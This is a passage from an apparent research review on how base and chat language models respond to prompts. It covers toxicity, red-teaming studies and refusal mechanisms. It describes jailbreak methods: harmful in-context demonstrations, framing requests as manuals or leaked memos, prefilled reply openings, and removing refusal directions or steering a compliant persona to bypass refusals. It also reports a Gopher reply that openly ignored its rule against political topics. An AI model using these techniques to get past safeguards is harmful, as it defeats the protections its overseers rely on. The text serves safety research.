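CTRL and CTRL-WIKI are the same network. CTRL's developers trained it with a label, called a control code, that indicates where each document came from, and a user can put any of these labels in front of a prompt. Gehman and colleagues' description of the models shows that CTRL-WIKI is CTRL with the Wikipedia label, although at one point they describe it as trained on Wikipedia alone and find its toxicity surprising.

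Without a prompt, the Wikipedia label produced significantly lower expected maximum toxicity than the other models. With a prompt, it lowered the toxicity probability only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.44 for non-toxic prompts and from 0.85 to 0.82 for toxic ones. The mixture account suggests that this is because the label is one token of evidence for an encyclopedia, while the prompts average about 12 tokens of general web text, often from the start of a hostile sentence.

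*BOLD* (2021) tested the same network on prompts from Wikipedia, where hostile wording was less likely to mask the label's effect. It compared the Wikipedia label with two labels for Reddit forums, one where people debate their opinions and one where they post passing thoughts. The Reddit labels produced more toxic text than the Wikipedia label, but across all the models and human texts in the study, fewer than 0.5% of texts were classified as toxic. The classifier probably missed some cases, since it caught only 67% of the texts that human raters called toxic in a small check.

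The difference was larger for regard, a measure that classifies whether a text portrays a group positively or negatively. With prompts about African Americans, 25.0% of continuations were negative under the Wikipedia label, 34.1% under the opinion label and 32.0% under the thoughts label. For European Americans, the figures were almost the same, at 25.1%, 33.2% and 31.8%. Since neither the network nor the prompts changed, this is quite strong evidence that a forum cue alone can worsen a base model's tone. However, the effect is moderate, and CTRL was explicitly trained to associate these labels with these forums.

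More recent work uses domain names as labels. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained base models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters with each page's domain name above its text. They left the names out for the last 10% of training so that the models would also work without them. To measure toxicity, they sampled 4,096 texts from a model trained this way and from a standard model, first with no context and then with Wikipedia's domain name at the start. Adding the name lowered average toxicity for both models, and more for the one trained with labels.

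The standard model's result is more relevant to framing attacks because an address affected its tone even though its training had not systematically paired addresses with documents. It presumably learned the connection from addresses in ordinary web text.

Gao and colleagues also tested the address of 4chan, an anonymous imageboard known for offensive posts, but they measured only its effect on accuracy, not on toxicity. The label-trained model scored 53.6% on a test of commonsense questions with the 4chan address at the top, compared with 54.7% with no address and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. Their toxicity test also had no user text after the address. CTRL's Wikipedia label worked well in that condition too, but had little effect once a prompt followed it.

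A web address is only a rough guide to genre, because one site can host news, fiction and arguments in the comments. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) covers training with labels for a document's topic and format as well as its address. Format labels would allow a more direct test, in which an experimenter puts the same opening lines under each label and scores the continuations for harm.

### Transcripts

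The speakers in a transcript can be courteous or vicious, so the layout alone should not influence tone much. *Scaling Language Models* tested a courteous case by giving the Gopher models a prompt that describes a conversation between Gopher and a fictional user, in which Gopher is to be respectful, polite and inclusive. The researchers adapted *RealToxicityPrompts* into questions from that user.

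With this prompt, toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upward, it tended to fall slightly, except in response to the most toxic questions. Askell and colleagues had found the same with their own assistant prompt and a different toxicity classifier. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at taking account of the instruction to be polite. If so, the same ability makes a large model ruder after a rude sentence and more polite when prompted to act as a polite assistant.

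The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the transcript format, because it added speaker labels and an instruction to be polite at the same time, and also changed the user's text from half-sentences to questions. A transcript of two people trading insults would have the same labels. The QAnon test also suggests that the layout offers little protection, since GPT-3 gave neutral answers in one list of questions and conspiratorial answers in another. The questions put to Gopher were also a fairly simple test, since they contained toxic language but weren't designed to make the model abandon its role.

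### Fiction

A story may need cruelty or menace, and readers don't take a character's words as the author's advice. So it is reasonable to expect a base model to produce text with a harmful tone in the middle of a violent scene, though the evidence for this is indirect.

Gehman and colleagues compared GPT-1, which was trained on English books, with the similarly sized GPT-2, which was trained on web pages. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-1 had a toxicity probability of 0.60, against 0.48 for GPT-2. GPT-1 also produced more toxic text without any prompt, which they suggest may be due to the high level of toxicity in its training books. This compares two training corpora using prompts that were all sentences from the web, so it does not show how a model trained on many genres responds to the opening of a story.

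Current base models have plenty of fiction to learn from. In the main web corpus that Gao and colleagues used, the fan fiction site fanfiction.net was the fifth most common source and supplied 0.148% of documents. Wikipedia, the most common, supplied 0.256%.

A fair test would present the same event as a story, a news report and a witness statement, then score the continuations separately for tone and content, because a villain's speech can be vicious without containing any usable information. Researchers have tested fiction and verse on chat models, where a fictional frame may work for different reasons than on base models.

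### Manuals

Because a manual's tone is neutral, the concern is almost entirely harm of content, and the toxicity studies are of little help here.

Some recent work measures harmful content from base models. Standard safety benchmarks consist largely of requests, which a base model may not answer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of harmful requests rephrased as text that a base model can complete. To use a harmless example, "Tell me how the thriller ends" might become "The thriller ends when". *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same kind of test, with material from four established safety benchmarks. Such work usually reports the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the model's output counts as harmful.

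An unfinished sentence removes the conversational setting in which a refusal would be natural, but it doesn't mark the text as a manual. "The thriller ends when" has no title, numbered steps or particular reader, and could as easily come from a film review as from an ushers' handbook. The two studies also set out to compare training methods rather than kinds of prompt. Maini and colleagues, for example, report that safety-focused training data reduced the overall attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. To test whether a manual draws more harmful content than other documents, an experimenter would have to give one model the same unfinished sentence with and without the manual around it.

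Maini and colleagues created dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, then turned them into educational articles to extend the ethical lessons beyond conversation. This suggests that they expected genre to matter. A base model that has seen refusals only in dialogues might be unlikely to refuse halfway through writing a set of instructions.

### Leaked documents

A leaked document is usually an email, memo or spreadsheet with some sign that it was never meant for the public. This suggests that the writer was addressing colleagues and had no reason to leave out names, figures or frank opinions. For example, a film distributor's internal memo might discuss a thriller's ending openly because everyone on the mailing list has already seen the film.

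An experimenter could test the effect of the leak itself by giving a base model the same unfinished memo with and without a note above it saying it was leaked. The experimenter would need to measure both how often the model supplies an ending and how often that ending is correct, since the model could invent the details.

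## How well does a prompt-made assistant hold up under attack?

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic found that their prompt of 14 sample conversations made base models less harmful, especially larger ones. A year later, the company paid people to attack models built with that prompt and found them no harder to break than models given a single sample conversation. The results differ partly because the tests were different. A prompt-made assistant does well on a fixed list of awkward inputs but much worse against someone who reads its replies and tries again.

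### Fixed tests

Askell and colleagues ran two tests with inputs chosen in advance. For the first, they wrote about 200 comparisons, roughly 50 each on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with the rest on other matters. Each comparison has a query and two replies, one better than the other. The model doesn't write anything. Instead, the researchers calculate for each reply

log [P(reply | query) / P(reply)],

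which is the amount by which the query raises the reply's log-probability. The model is correct if the better reply gets the higher figure. Dividing by P(reply) keeps a long reply from losing just because long texts are improbable. With the 14 conversations in the prompt, accuracy was higher and improved more with model size. Larger models did better even on the harmlessness comparisons, although the prompt contains no refusals.

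The second test compared the prompted model with a base model given no sample conversation, using 1,000 openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, half of them toxic. Without the prompt, the toxicity of the continuations rose steadily with model size. The prompt lowered toxicity for both kinds of opening. For toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became large at around 12 billion parameters.

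URIAL, the short prompt with three restyled answers, also did very well on fixed inputs. Lin and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to base models and had ChatGPT score the safety of each reply from 1 to 5. With only headings to mark the query and the answer, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 1.50. With URIAL it averaged 4.96, close to the 5.00 of Meta's chat version. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with URIAL, and to 4.97 with five more samples, one of them about safety. Sample questions with unstyled answers raised the smaller model only to 1.97, so a question-and-answer layout provides little safety without URIAL's rules, tone or sample refusal.

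Suppose a fixed test sends the cinema's assistant the same 200 questions about film endings and counts the spoilers. A customer who wants to know an ending might instead respond to a refusal by asking which characters could return in a sequel, then why the others couldn't.

### Live attacks by people

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to red-team language models, or try to make them behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, with four versions of each size.

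| Version | How it produces a reply | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A base model continues a prompt with one sample conversation | The baseline |
| Prompted | The same base model, under the influence of the 14-conversation prompt | No significant improvement on the plain version |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies, and a second model picks the two least harmful | The hardest to attack overall |
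| Reinforcement learning | Further training rewards replies that the second model scores highly | Improves with size, and matches rejection sampling at 52 billion parameters on the harmlessness score |

Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers assigned models at random, and the workers did not know which version they were talking to. The researchers also scored every reply for harmlessness with the second model in the table, which they had trained on the workers' choices, and kept the lowest score from each conversation.

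Neither measure showed that the 14 conversations helped. The workers' ratings were about the same for the plain and prompted models, and the harmlessness scores differed little. At 52 billion parameters, the plain model appeared less harmful than the prompted one. Larger prompted models were also no more resistant than smaller ones, contrary to the trend in the fixed tests.

The workers' ratings are quite noisy. When three other people rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template. The main results held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each worker's ability and for how harmful the worker's stated aim was. Noise could still hide a small benefit from the prompt, but a large one should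 have been visible because every version at every size received more than 1,100 attacks.

It is less clear which version of the model the workers attacked. Ganguli and colleagues describe the prompted version as a model with 14 conversations in its context, but they also made context-distilled copies, which need no prompt. If the workers talked to these copies, there was no developer's transcript in the context for an attack to displace.

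### Reconciling the two results

Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the openings in the toxicity test are less adversarial than a person in conversation. This probably explains much of the difference, but the two studies also measured harm differently. The toxicity test averaged over continuations. In the other study, a worker who took four turns saw eight replies and picked the worse of each pair, and the conversation was scored by its worst moment. Suppose a prompt cuts the chance of a bad reply from 30% to 20%. The average would fall by a third, but the chance of at least one bad reply in eight independent attempts would fall only from 94% to 83%.

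The baselines also differed, since the toxicity test compared 14 conversations with none, while the workers compared 14 with one. Ganguli and colleagues needed at least one because a base model with no sample conversation rarely keeps to the dialogue format. That one conversation may already provide most of the protection. In Lin and colleagues' test, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.88 for safety with URIAL's rules and a single sample about renewable energy, against 4.96 with all three samples. If Anthropic's prompt works in a similar way, the workers were comparing two polite assistants that differed mainly in how many sample conversations they had.

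The other 13 conversations did have some effect. In a separate experiment by Askell and colleagues, contractors comparing replies side by side seemed to find those from the full prompt more helpful and honest than those from a prompt with one conversation. So the extra conversations may improve an assistant's ordinary answers without making it harder to attack. Running the toxicity test on a model with the one-conversation prompt would show how much of the earlier benefit came from the first conversation.

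The rejection-sampling result indicates that the prompted model did not always respond badly to attacks. Rejection sampling keeps only 2 of every 16 replies from the prompted model, yet it was the hardest version to break. The prompted model must therefore often have produced at least two fairly harmless replies to an attack, although Ganguli and colleagues note that the replies kept tended to be evasive. The prompt can make harmless replies quite likely and still fail against an attacker who needs only one harmful reply.

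A frame's chance of success is w · q_D + (1 − w) · q_A, and these attacks mostly concern q_A, the chance that the assistant itself produces the unwanted text. A worker who coaxes an insult out of the assistant over four turns has not necessarily made the model continue another kind of document. Across all versions, workers reported success in about 35% of attacks, so q_A can be well above zero in a live conversation. The experiment provides much less information about w, the probability that a framed document displaces the assistant.

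### Attacks written by another model

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one copy of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher to attack another. The target was the base model, made into an assistant only by putting the polite Gopher prompt from *Scaling Language Models* before each conversation. The prompt includes a sample dialogue in which Gopher declines to offer political opinions.

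The attacking copy was a base model prompted with the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the document by filling in the list. Perez and colleagues collected half a million questions this way and used a classifier to judge the assistant's replies. The classifier labeled 18,444 replies (3.7%) as offensive. About five in six of these were replies to questions it had labeled inoffensive.

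The researchers then made the questions harder. When the attacker's prompt included sample questions that had already drawn offensive replies, the rate rose to 7.7%. Fine-tuning the attacker on such questions raised it to 8.7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for drawing offensive replies, raised it to 42.3% in the most aggressive setting. A set of opening questions written by paid human adversaries drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time.

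The 42.3% figure mostly reflects one weakness, since 78% of the questions in that setting contained the word "invisible", such as what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The lower figures, such as 3.7%, could include many false alarms because the classifier agreed with human labels about 85% of the time on its own test data. Perez and colleagues also did not ask Gopher the questions without its prompt, so their results show that the prompted assistant could be made to fail often, but not how much the prompt helped.

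Some of the failures show that a written rule can be weak when it is just part of the text. One reply began with a bracketed note that it was ignoring the request not to discuss political, social and religious issues, and then answered the question. Other replies mentioned what Gopher's creators would want before going against it. A base model was trained on many texts in which characters knowingly break rules, so stating a rule may lead it to write a character who breaks the rule as well as one who obeys it.

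Perez and colleagues also generated whole conversations, 4,000 for each attack method, with up to eight turns per speaker. Under every adversarial method, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on. The more offensive replies there had been in a row, the more likely the next one was to be offensive. The mixture account predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if the attacker had been more provocative in those conversations. An experimenter could separate these explanations by replacing one early reply with a polite one, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether later replies become less offensive.

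### Safe samples and harmful samples

The attackers in these experiments could write only the user's turn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when the attacker writes the whole prompt. They asked five base models 240 harmful questions, 30 in each of eight categories such as fraud and malware. One condition used the URIAL prompt, and another used a prompt containing harmful demonstrations.

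GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects:

- relevance, or how well the answer obeys the malicious request
- clarity, or how concise and well organised it is
- factuality, or how accurate it is
- depth, or how much evidence it gives for its points
- detail, or how technical it is

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the answers and told it not to lower scores for illegal or unethical content. They refined the grading instructions until people approved 87.5% of GPT-4's explanations. Relevance is the best measure of whether the assistant held up, since a refusal or an off-topic answer gets a relevance score of 1.

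| Base model | Relevance with only query and answer labels | Relevance with URIAL | Relevance with harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 3.93 | 2.52 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 3.70 | 1.32 | 4.25 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.55 | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Baichuan2, 7 billion | 3.05 | 2.57 | 4.41 |
| InternLM, 7 billion | 3.25 | 3.02 | 4.30 |

URIAL reduced obedience in all five models, by amounts ranging from 0.23 points for InternLM to 2.38 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The largest model averaged 1.22. Since no answer can score below 1, at most 5.5% of its answers, or about 13 of the 240, could have scored 5, the score for full compliance.

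The score of 2.52 for the smallest Llama 2 model is harder to interpret. It could come from a model that half obeys most requests, or from one that refuses 62% of them and fully obeys the other 38%. The mixture account makes the second pattern more likely, but an average can't distinguish them. The score looks worse than the 4.29 out of 5 for safety that Lin and colleagues found with the same model and prompt. The two studies used different questions and judges, so the gap gives some idea of how much a fixed test depends on its questions.

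With URIAL in the prompt, the two larger Llama 2 models resisted much better than the smallest one, which agrees with the trend that Askell and colleagues found. But size gave little protection against harmful demonstrations, which brought the 70-billion-parameter model to 4.22. That model could be among the safest in the table or among the most compliant with harmful requests, depending on the samples at the top of its context.

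Wang and colleagues measure overall risk by averaging all five scores, which is misleading for URIAL because a polite refusal can be both clear and accurate. By that measure, URIAL made every model more dangerous. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose from 3.13 to 3.29 even though its obedience fell sharply, because its answers scored 4.99 for both clarity and factuality.

Wang and colleagues replaced URIAL's prompt with the harmful demonstrations, so this experiment also did not test whether such demonstrations can override URIAL when both are in the context. The comparison applies only to an attacker who controls the whole context. A user of the cinema's chat window could only add harmful demonstrations after the developer's safe ones, where their effect could be considerably weaker.

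### A document frame against a standing prompt

None of these experiments was designed to test a half-finished document in the user's turn, with URIAL or Anthropic's prompt still above it. Ganguli and colleagues' workers could have tried this, but their instructions asked them to hold a conversation about a single topic. Reviewers also labeled attacks by subject, such as bullying or hate speech, and not by form. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff got the reinforcement-learning model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character. They did not find this attack in the workers' data, so even a collection of nearly 39,000 attacks can miss an entire type.

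Most of those transcripts are public, so someone could sort them by form to see whether any workers pasted in stories, forum threads or manuals. This would take little effort, but it would not give a fair comparison, because the workers who thought to paste in such text might also have been the most skilful.

A direct experiment would be fairly simple to run with the cinema's assistant. The experimenter needs three rates for the same set of films:

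- q_A, how often the assistant reveals an ending when a customer just asks
- q_D, how often the base model reveals an ending when it continues the ushers' handbook with no assistant in the prompt
- r, how often an ending appears when the customer pastes the handbook page into the chat

The formula for a frame's success then gives the probability that the handbook displaced the assistant:

w = (r − q_A) / (q_D − q_A)

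If the assistant reveals 2% of endings, the handbook alone reveals 60%, and the pasted page reveals 31%, then w is 0.5. This assumes that when the assistant is displaced, the model writes the same handbook it would write on its own, which the experimenter could check by reading the outputs.

The experimenter could then repeat the test with one sample conversation and with 14. If the argument about quoted transcripts is right, w should hardly change. If w fell sharply with the longer prompt, the extra conversations would be protecting the assistant from framing even though they did not protect it from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

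## Do today's base models refuse on their own?

Many recent base models decline harmful requests even when the prompt contains little more than the request and a pair of speaker labels. They have picked up some tendency to refuse from their training data, so they can refuse without a developer's text telling them to be careful. How often they refuse varies from almost never to nearly always, depending on the model and the prompt.

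Researchers commonly assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described them this way in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Later that year, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*.

### Measured refusal rates

Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase, such as an apology or a reminder that the speaker is an AI, and also read replies as a check. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not simply failing to answer.

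All three prompts labelled the reply as an assistant's. Qwen's base model worked well with the chat template of its tuned version, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the researchers adjusted the labels. For LLaMA 1, they left out the usual introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, because it could have prompted the base model to behave that way. The 48% refusal rate therefore comes from a prompt that labels the reply as an assistant's without describing how the assistant behaves.

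A follow-up comment under the post by Kissane and colleagues shows how much a description in the prompt can increase refusals. Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only speaker labels. With the two-sentence introduction that was missing from LLaMA 1's prompt, it refused 100%, although the introduction doesn't mention refusing. Many of the replies were "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't help. The comment gives no figure for harmless requests, so Pythia may have been declining everything.

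Newer base models vary even more in how often they refuse. Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, sent 200 harmful requests directly to three recent base models and their tuned versions. The Qwen 3.5 base model refused 195 of them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also measured refusal in Llama 3.1, one of the other two base models. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, reports a base model that hardly ever refuses.

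| Base model | Harmful requests | Base model refused | Tuned version refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 100 | 48% | 90% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 200 | 97.5% | 100% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 47.5% | 96% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 21% | 98% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Ministral 3 8B | 200 | 29.5% | 85.5% | Peng and colleagues |
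| OLMo 2 1B | 60 | Few | Nearly all | Labunets |

The two Llama 3.1 rows are for the same base model, but one rate is more than twice the other. The studies used different requests, and Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot, so comparisons between studies are unreliable. Peng and colleagues gave every model the same requests, and the base models still differed by 68 percentage points, while the tuned versions differed by less than 15.

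OLMo 2's low refusal rate probably has more to do with its training data than its size. It has only a billion parameters, but the Qwen 1.5 model has half as many, and many of that model's refusals closely resembled those of a chat model.

### Is it the same refusal as in a chat model?

A base model could refuse by the same internal means as its chat version, or it could produce similar words in some other way. Kissane and colleagues investigated this with a method from Arditi and colleagues. At each token the network computes lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 32 harmful instructions and for 32 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

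r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations should make a model refuse more. Removing it means subtracting from every activation h whatever part of h points along r:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If refusal depends on this direction, the model should now stop refusing.

In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, a refusal direction taken from the chat version also worked in the base model. Adding it raised the base models' refusal rates above 88% and also made them refuse harmless requests. Removing it almost eliminated refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat tuning had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

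LLaMA 1 was different. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still produced refusals, though the base model's own direction often produced the incompetent kind. Removing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Vicuna stopped refusing when its own direction was removed, but not when the base model's was. Tuning seems to have given this model a largely new way of refusing. However, LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, which could account for part of the difference.

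The evidence for newer models is also mixed. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* tested transfer in the opposite direction, from base to chat. Removing the Llama 3.1 chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction from the chat model only cut them to 95%. Transfer was similarly limited in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues had found a shared mechanism. The two findings are compatible, because a base model may already respond to the chat model's direction while the chat model relies on something the base model's direction doesn't capture. If so, calling the mechanism "shared" overstates the overlap, and tuning does more than strengthen an existing signal.

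### The first words of a reply

A refusal rate also doesn't show how much a base model can vary between refusing and helping. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, using Olmo 3 7B, a base model whose training data is public. They gave it 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts with similar wording, such as a question about killing a computer process. The prompts had plain speaker labels, and the model wrote eight replies to each. A classifier judged separately whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

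When the model generated its own first words, it refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts and 5.5% of safe ones. It gave harmful replies to 27.3% of unsafe prompts. The remaining replies to unsafe prompts, about one in six of the total, were neither refusals nor harmful, so not every reply that failed to refuse complied. The harmful label can also overstate compliance, since it includes replies that only begin to help or repeat the request.

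The researchers then supplied the first few words of the reply and let the model continue. When the reply began with an apology, all but 7 of about 1,600 replies to unsafe prompts were refusals, but the model also refused safe requests. A casual word of assent lowered refusals of unsafe prompts to 38.3% and raised harmful replies to 42.4%. Putting the same word after a paragraph break instead raised refusals to 81.9% and lowered harmful replies to 0.2%. The sample replies with the paragraph break began with reasoning about what the user wanted, similar to the worked-out reasoning in part of the model's training data.

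This last effect was specific to Olmo. In two Qwen 3 base models, the apology and a plain agreement had much the same effects as in Olmo, but the version with the paragraph break lowered refusals. Chat models are also sensitive to this kind of prefill.

These results fit the mixture account, in which an early apology makes a full refusal much more likely. An agreement ranked second and an apology sixth among Olmo's most probable openings for a reply to an unsafe prompt, so both had some probability. A single refusal rate therefore summarises many replies that could have been either refusals or agreements.

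Wang, Dravid and colleagues also found causal evidence that opening words get their effect from training data. They replaced "okay", a common opening of worked reasoning, with "chicken" throughout a portion of the training data and retrained the model on it. When replies started with "chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. They didn't try a similar edit for refusals.

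### Where the refusals come from

**Chatbot transcripts on the web.** After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people posted many of its replies online, and later web collections probably include some of its refusals. This would explain why newer base models often refuse in a chat model's words. It can't explain every refusal, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests, and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) dates its web data to between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT. Pythia's refusals are also hard to explain this way, because it was trained on the Pile, and a commenter who searched the Pile for such refusals found none.

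**Filtering.** Developers often remove unsafe text before training. Google's report on Gemma 2, for example, describes filtering out "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Removing harmful answers makes refusals a larger share of what follows a harmful request, but this effect is limited. Suppose that, in unfiltered text, 10% of harmful requests to an assistant lead to a refusal, 30% to a harmful answer and 60% to something else. Removing every harmful answer would raise the share of refusals only to 14%, far below the 97.5% measured for Qwen 3.5.

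Filtering may matter more once tuning begins. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse health questions. A model whose earlier training data had the relevant tokens removed then refused such questions considerably more often than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers measured refusals only after this training, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering makes a base model refuse.

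**Synthetic and instruction data.** Some developers mix model-written text, or instructions paired with good answers, into the data for next-token training. A commenter on Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Qwen 2's developers report using both, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. If the example answers include refusals, a base model can learn to refuse much as a chat model does. This is the most plausible explanation for very high refusal rates like Qwen 3.5's, but it is still a guess about that model. Peng and colleagues also suggest that filtering or explicit safety examples in pretraining may be responsible. The general idea has some experimental support. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections to the pretraining text cut a base model's attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in a variant, before any tuning.

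A model trained this way is still a base model, but its training text contains a lot of assistant behaviour, so it is a poor substitute for GPT-3 or Pythia in an experiment on framing.

**How assistants behave in ordinary text.** Long before chatbots, human assistants in stories, letters and workplace writing sometimes refused requests, especially harmful ones. One commenter said this made the models' refusals unsurprising. Another added that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant". Of the four explanations, only this one comfortably covers LLaMA 1 and Pythia. It fits the incompetent refusals less well, because someone who doesn't understand a request isn't objecting to it.

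The explanations can all be true. Ordinary text probably gives even older models some tendency to refuse when they write as an assistant. Chatbot transcripts and instruction data would then make refusals more frequent and give them their familiar wording. Nobody has separated these contributions by training otherwise identical models with and without each kind of data.

### What this means for a framed document

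If base models refuse because they are writing as an assistant, they should not refuse when the document has no assistant in it. Even a base model that declines nearly every direct request should then write a manual or a forum thread on the same subject. No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction directly. The refusal rates above come from direct requests, and most of the prompts labelled the reply as an assistant's.

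A tendency to refuse as an assistant lowers q_A, the chance that the assistant produces the unwanted text, even without a developer's prompt. It doesn't by itself change q_D, the chance of that text appearing within the framed document. Training on many assistant conversations could also raise the initial odds that a text is an assistant transcript, but the worked example suggests that an attacker could offset this with a modest number of extra frame tokens.

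The effect of framing a request as a manual should depend on why the model refuses. A model that learned to refuse from transcripts and instruction data learned to do so mainly in conversation, so the manual framing should avoid the refusal. A model trained on data with the harmful passages removed may be unable to give much detail on the subject in any genre. It would continue the manual fluently but omit the important details or get them wrong. Neither model would refuse, so only a separate score for harmful content would show the difference.

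One reason to doubt the prediction is that a base model can detect harmful content without any assistant present. Arditi and colleagues gave base models instructions with no labels around them, and the refusal direction still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones much as it did in the chat versions. Harmful content may therefore prompt something like refusal in any kind of document. Or the model may detect the content everywhere but refuse only when it is writing as a character who would refuse.

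The closest evidence for the second possibility comes from chat models. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction in the activations that corresponds to a compliant persona and added it while the Llama 3.1 chat model processed 313 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the replies bypassed the safeguard, and 56.2% were degenerate, a label that includes incoherent text. Removing the persona direction at the same layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at a nearby layer had no effect. Strengthening the refusal direction partly restored refusals when done in later layers, but not in early ones. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computed that it should refuse and that the persona blocked this from reaching the output. The effect was weaker in a Qwen 2.5 chat model, where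 refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

However, their persona was a compliant one, and the experiment changed activations instead of the document. They also found that the refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the direction that represents the default assistant. But the angle between two directions is evidently a poor guide to whether one affects the other, because the compliant persona's direction was also nearly at right angles to the refusal direction and still suppressed almost every refusal in Llama. The angle is therefore weak evidence against tying refusal to the assistant.

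A direct test would need only a base model and a set of requests that it usually refuses as an assistant. The experimenter would present the subject of each request in three ways: as a question to an assistant, as the same question to a speaker with another label, and as an unfinished manual with no speakers. The experimenter would also include matched harmless subjects to measure how many of the refusals were just failures to understand. If refusals disappeared in the manual, the experimenter could add a line at the top saying that an AI assistant had drafted it, and change nothing else. If the refusals then returned, that would be good evidence that the model refuses because it is writing as an assistant.

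## What does chat tuning change, and what does it leave in place?

A base model writes as an assistant only while the text suggests one, but chat tuning makes the assistant the default. Developers train the model on many conversations, all in one fixed format, in which the same helpful character writes every reply and refuses some requests. Afterwards the model answers as that character without sample conversations in its prompt. The base model's other tendencies remain, though, and several experiments have found where they reappear.

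### The assistant among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where the default assistant sits among the characters a chat model can play. They told three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles and asked each role the same 240 questions. They averaged the model's activations over each role's replies, then looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main one ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but much closer to the middle of the others.

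The researchers then defined an "Assistant Axis":

v = mean activation (default assistant) − mean activation (other roles)

Much of this structure seems to exist before tuning. When Gemma's base model processed the chat model's replies, the roles differed along nearly the same directions as in the chat model. The researchers also added the chat models' axis to the activations of two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Tuning apparently builds the assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base model can already write. This fits the suggestion that older base models learned refusal from human assistants in ordinary text.

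A chat model can also drift away from its default assistant persona without being attacked. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The chat models stayed close to the persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI.

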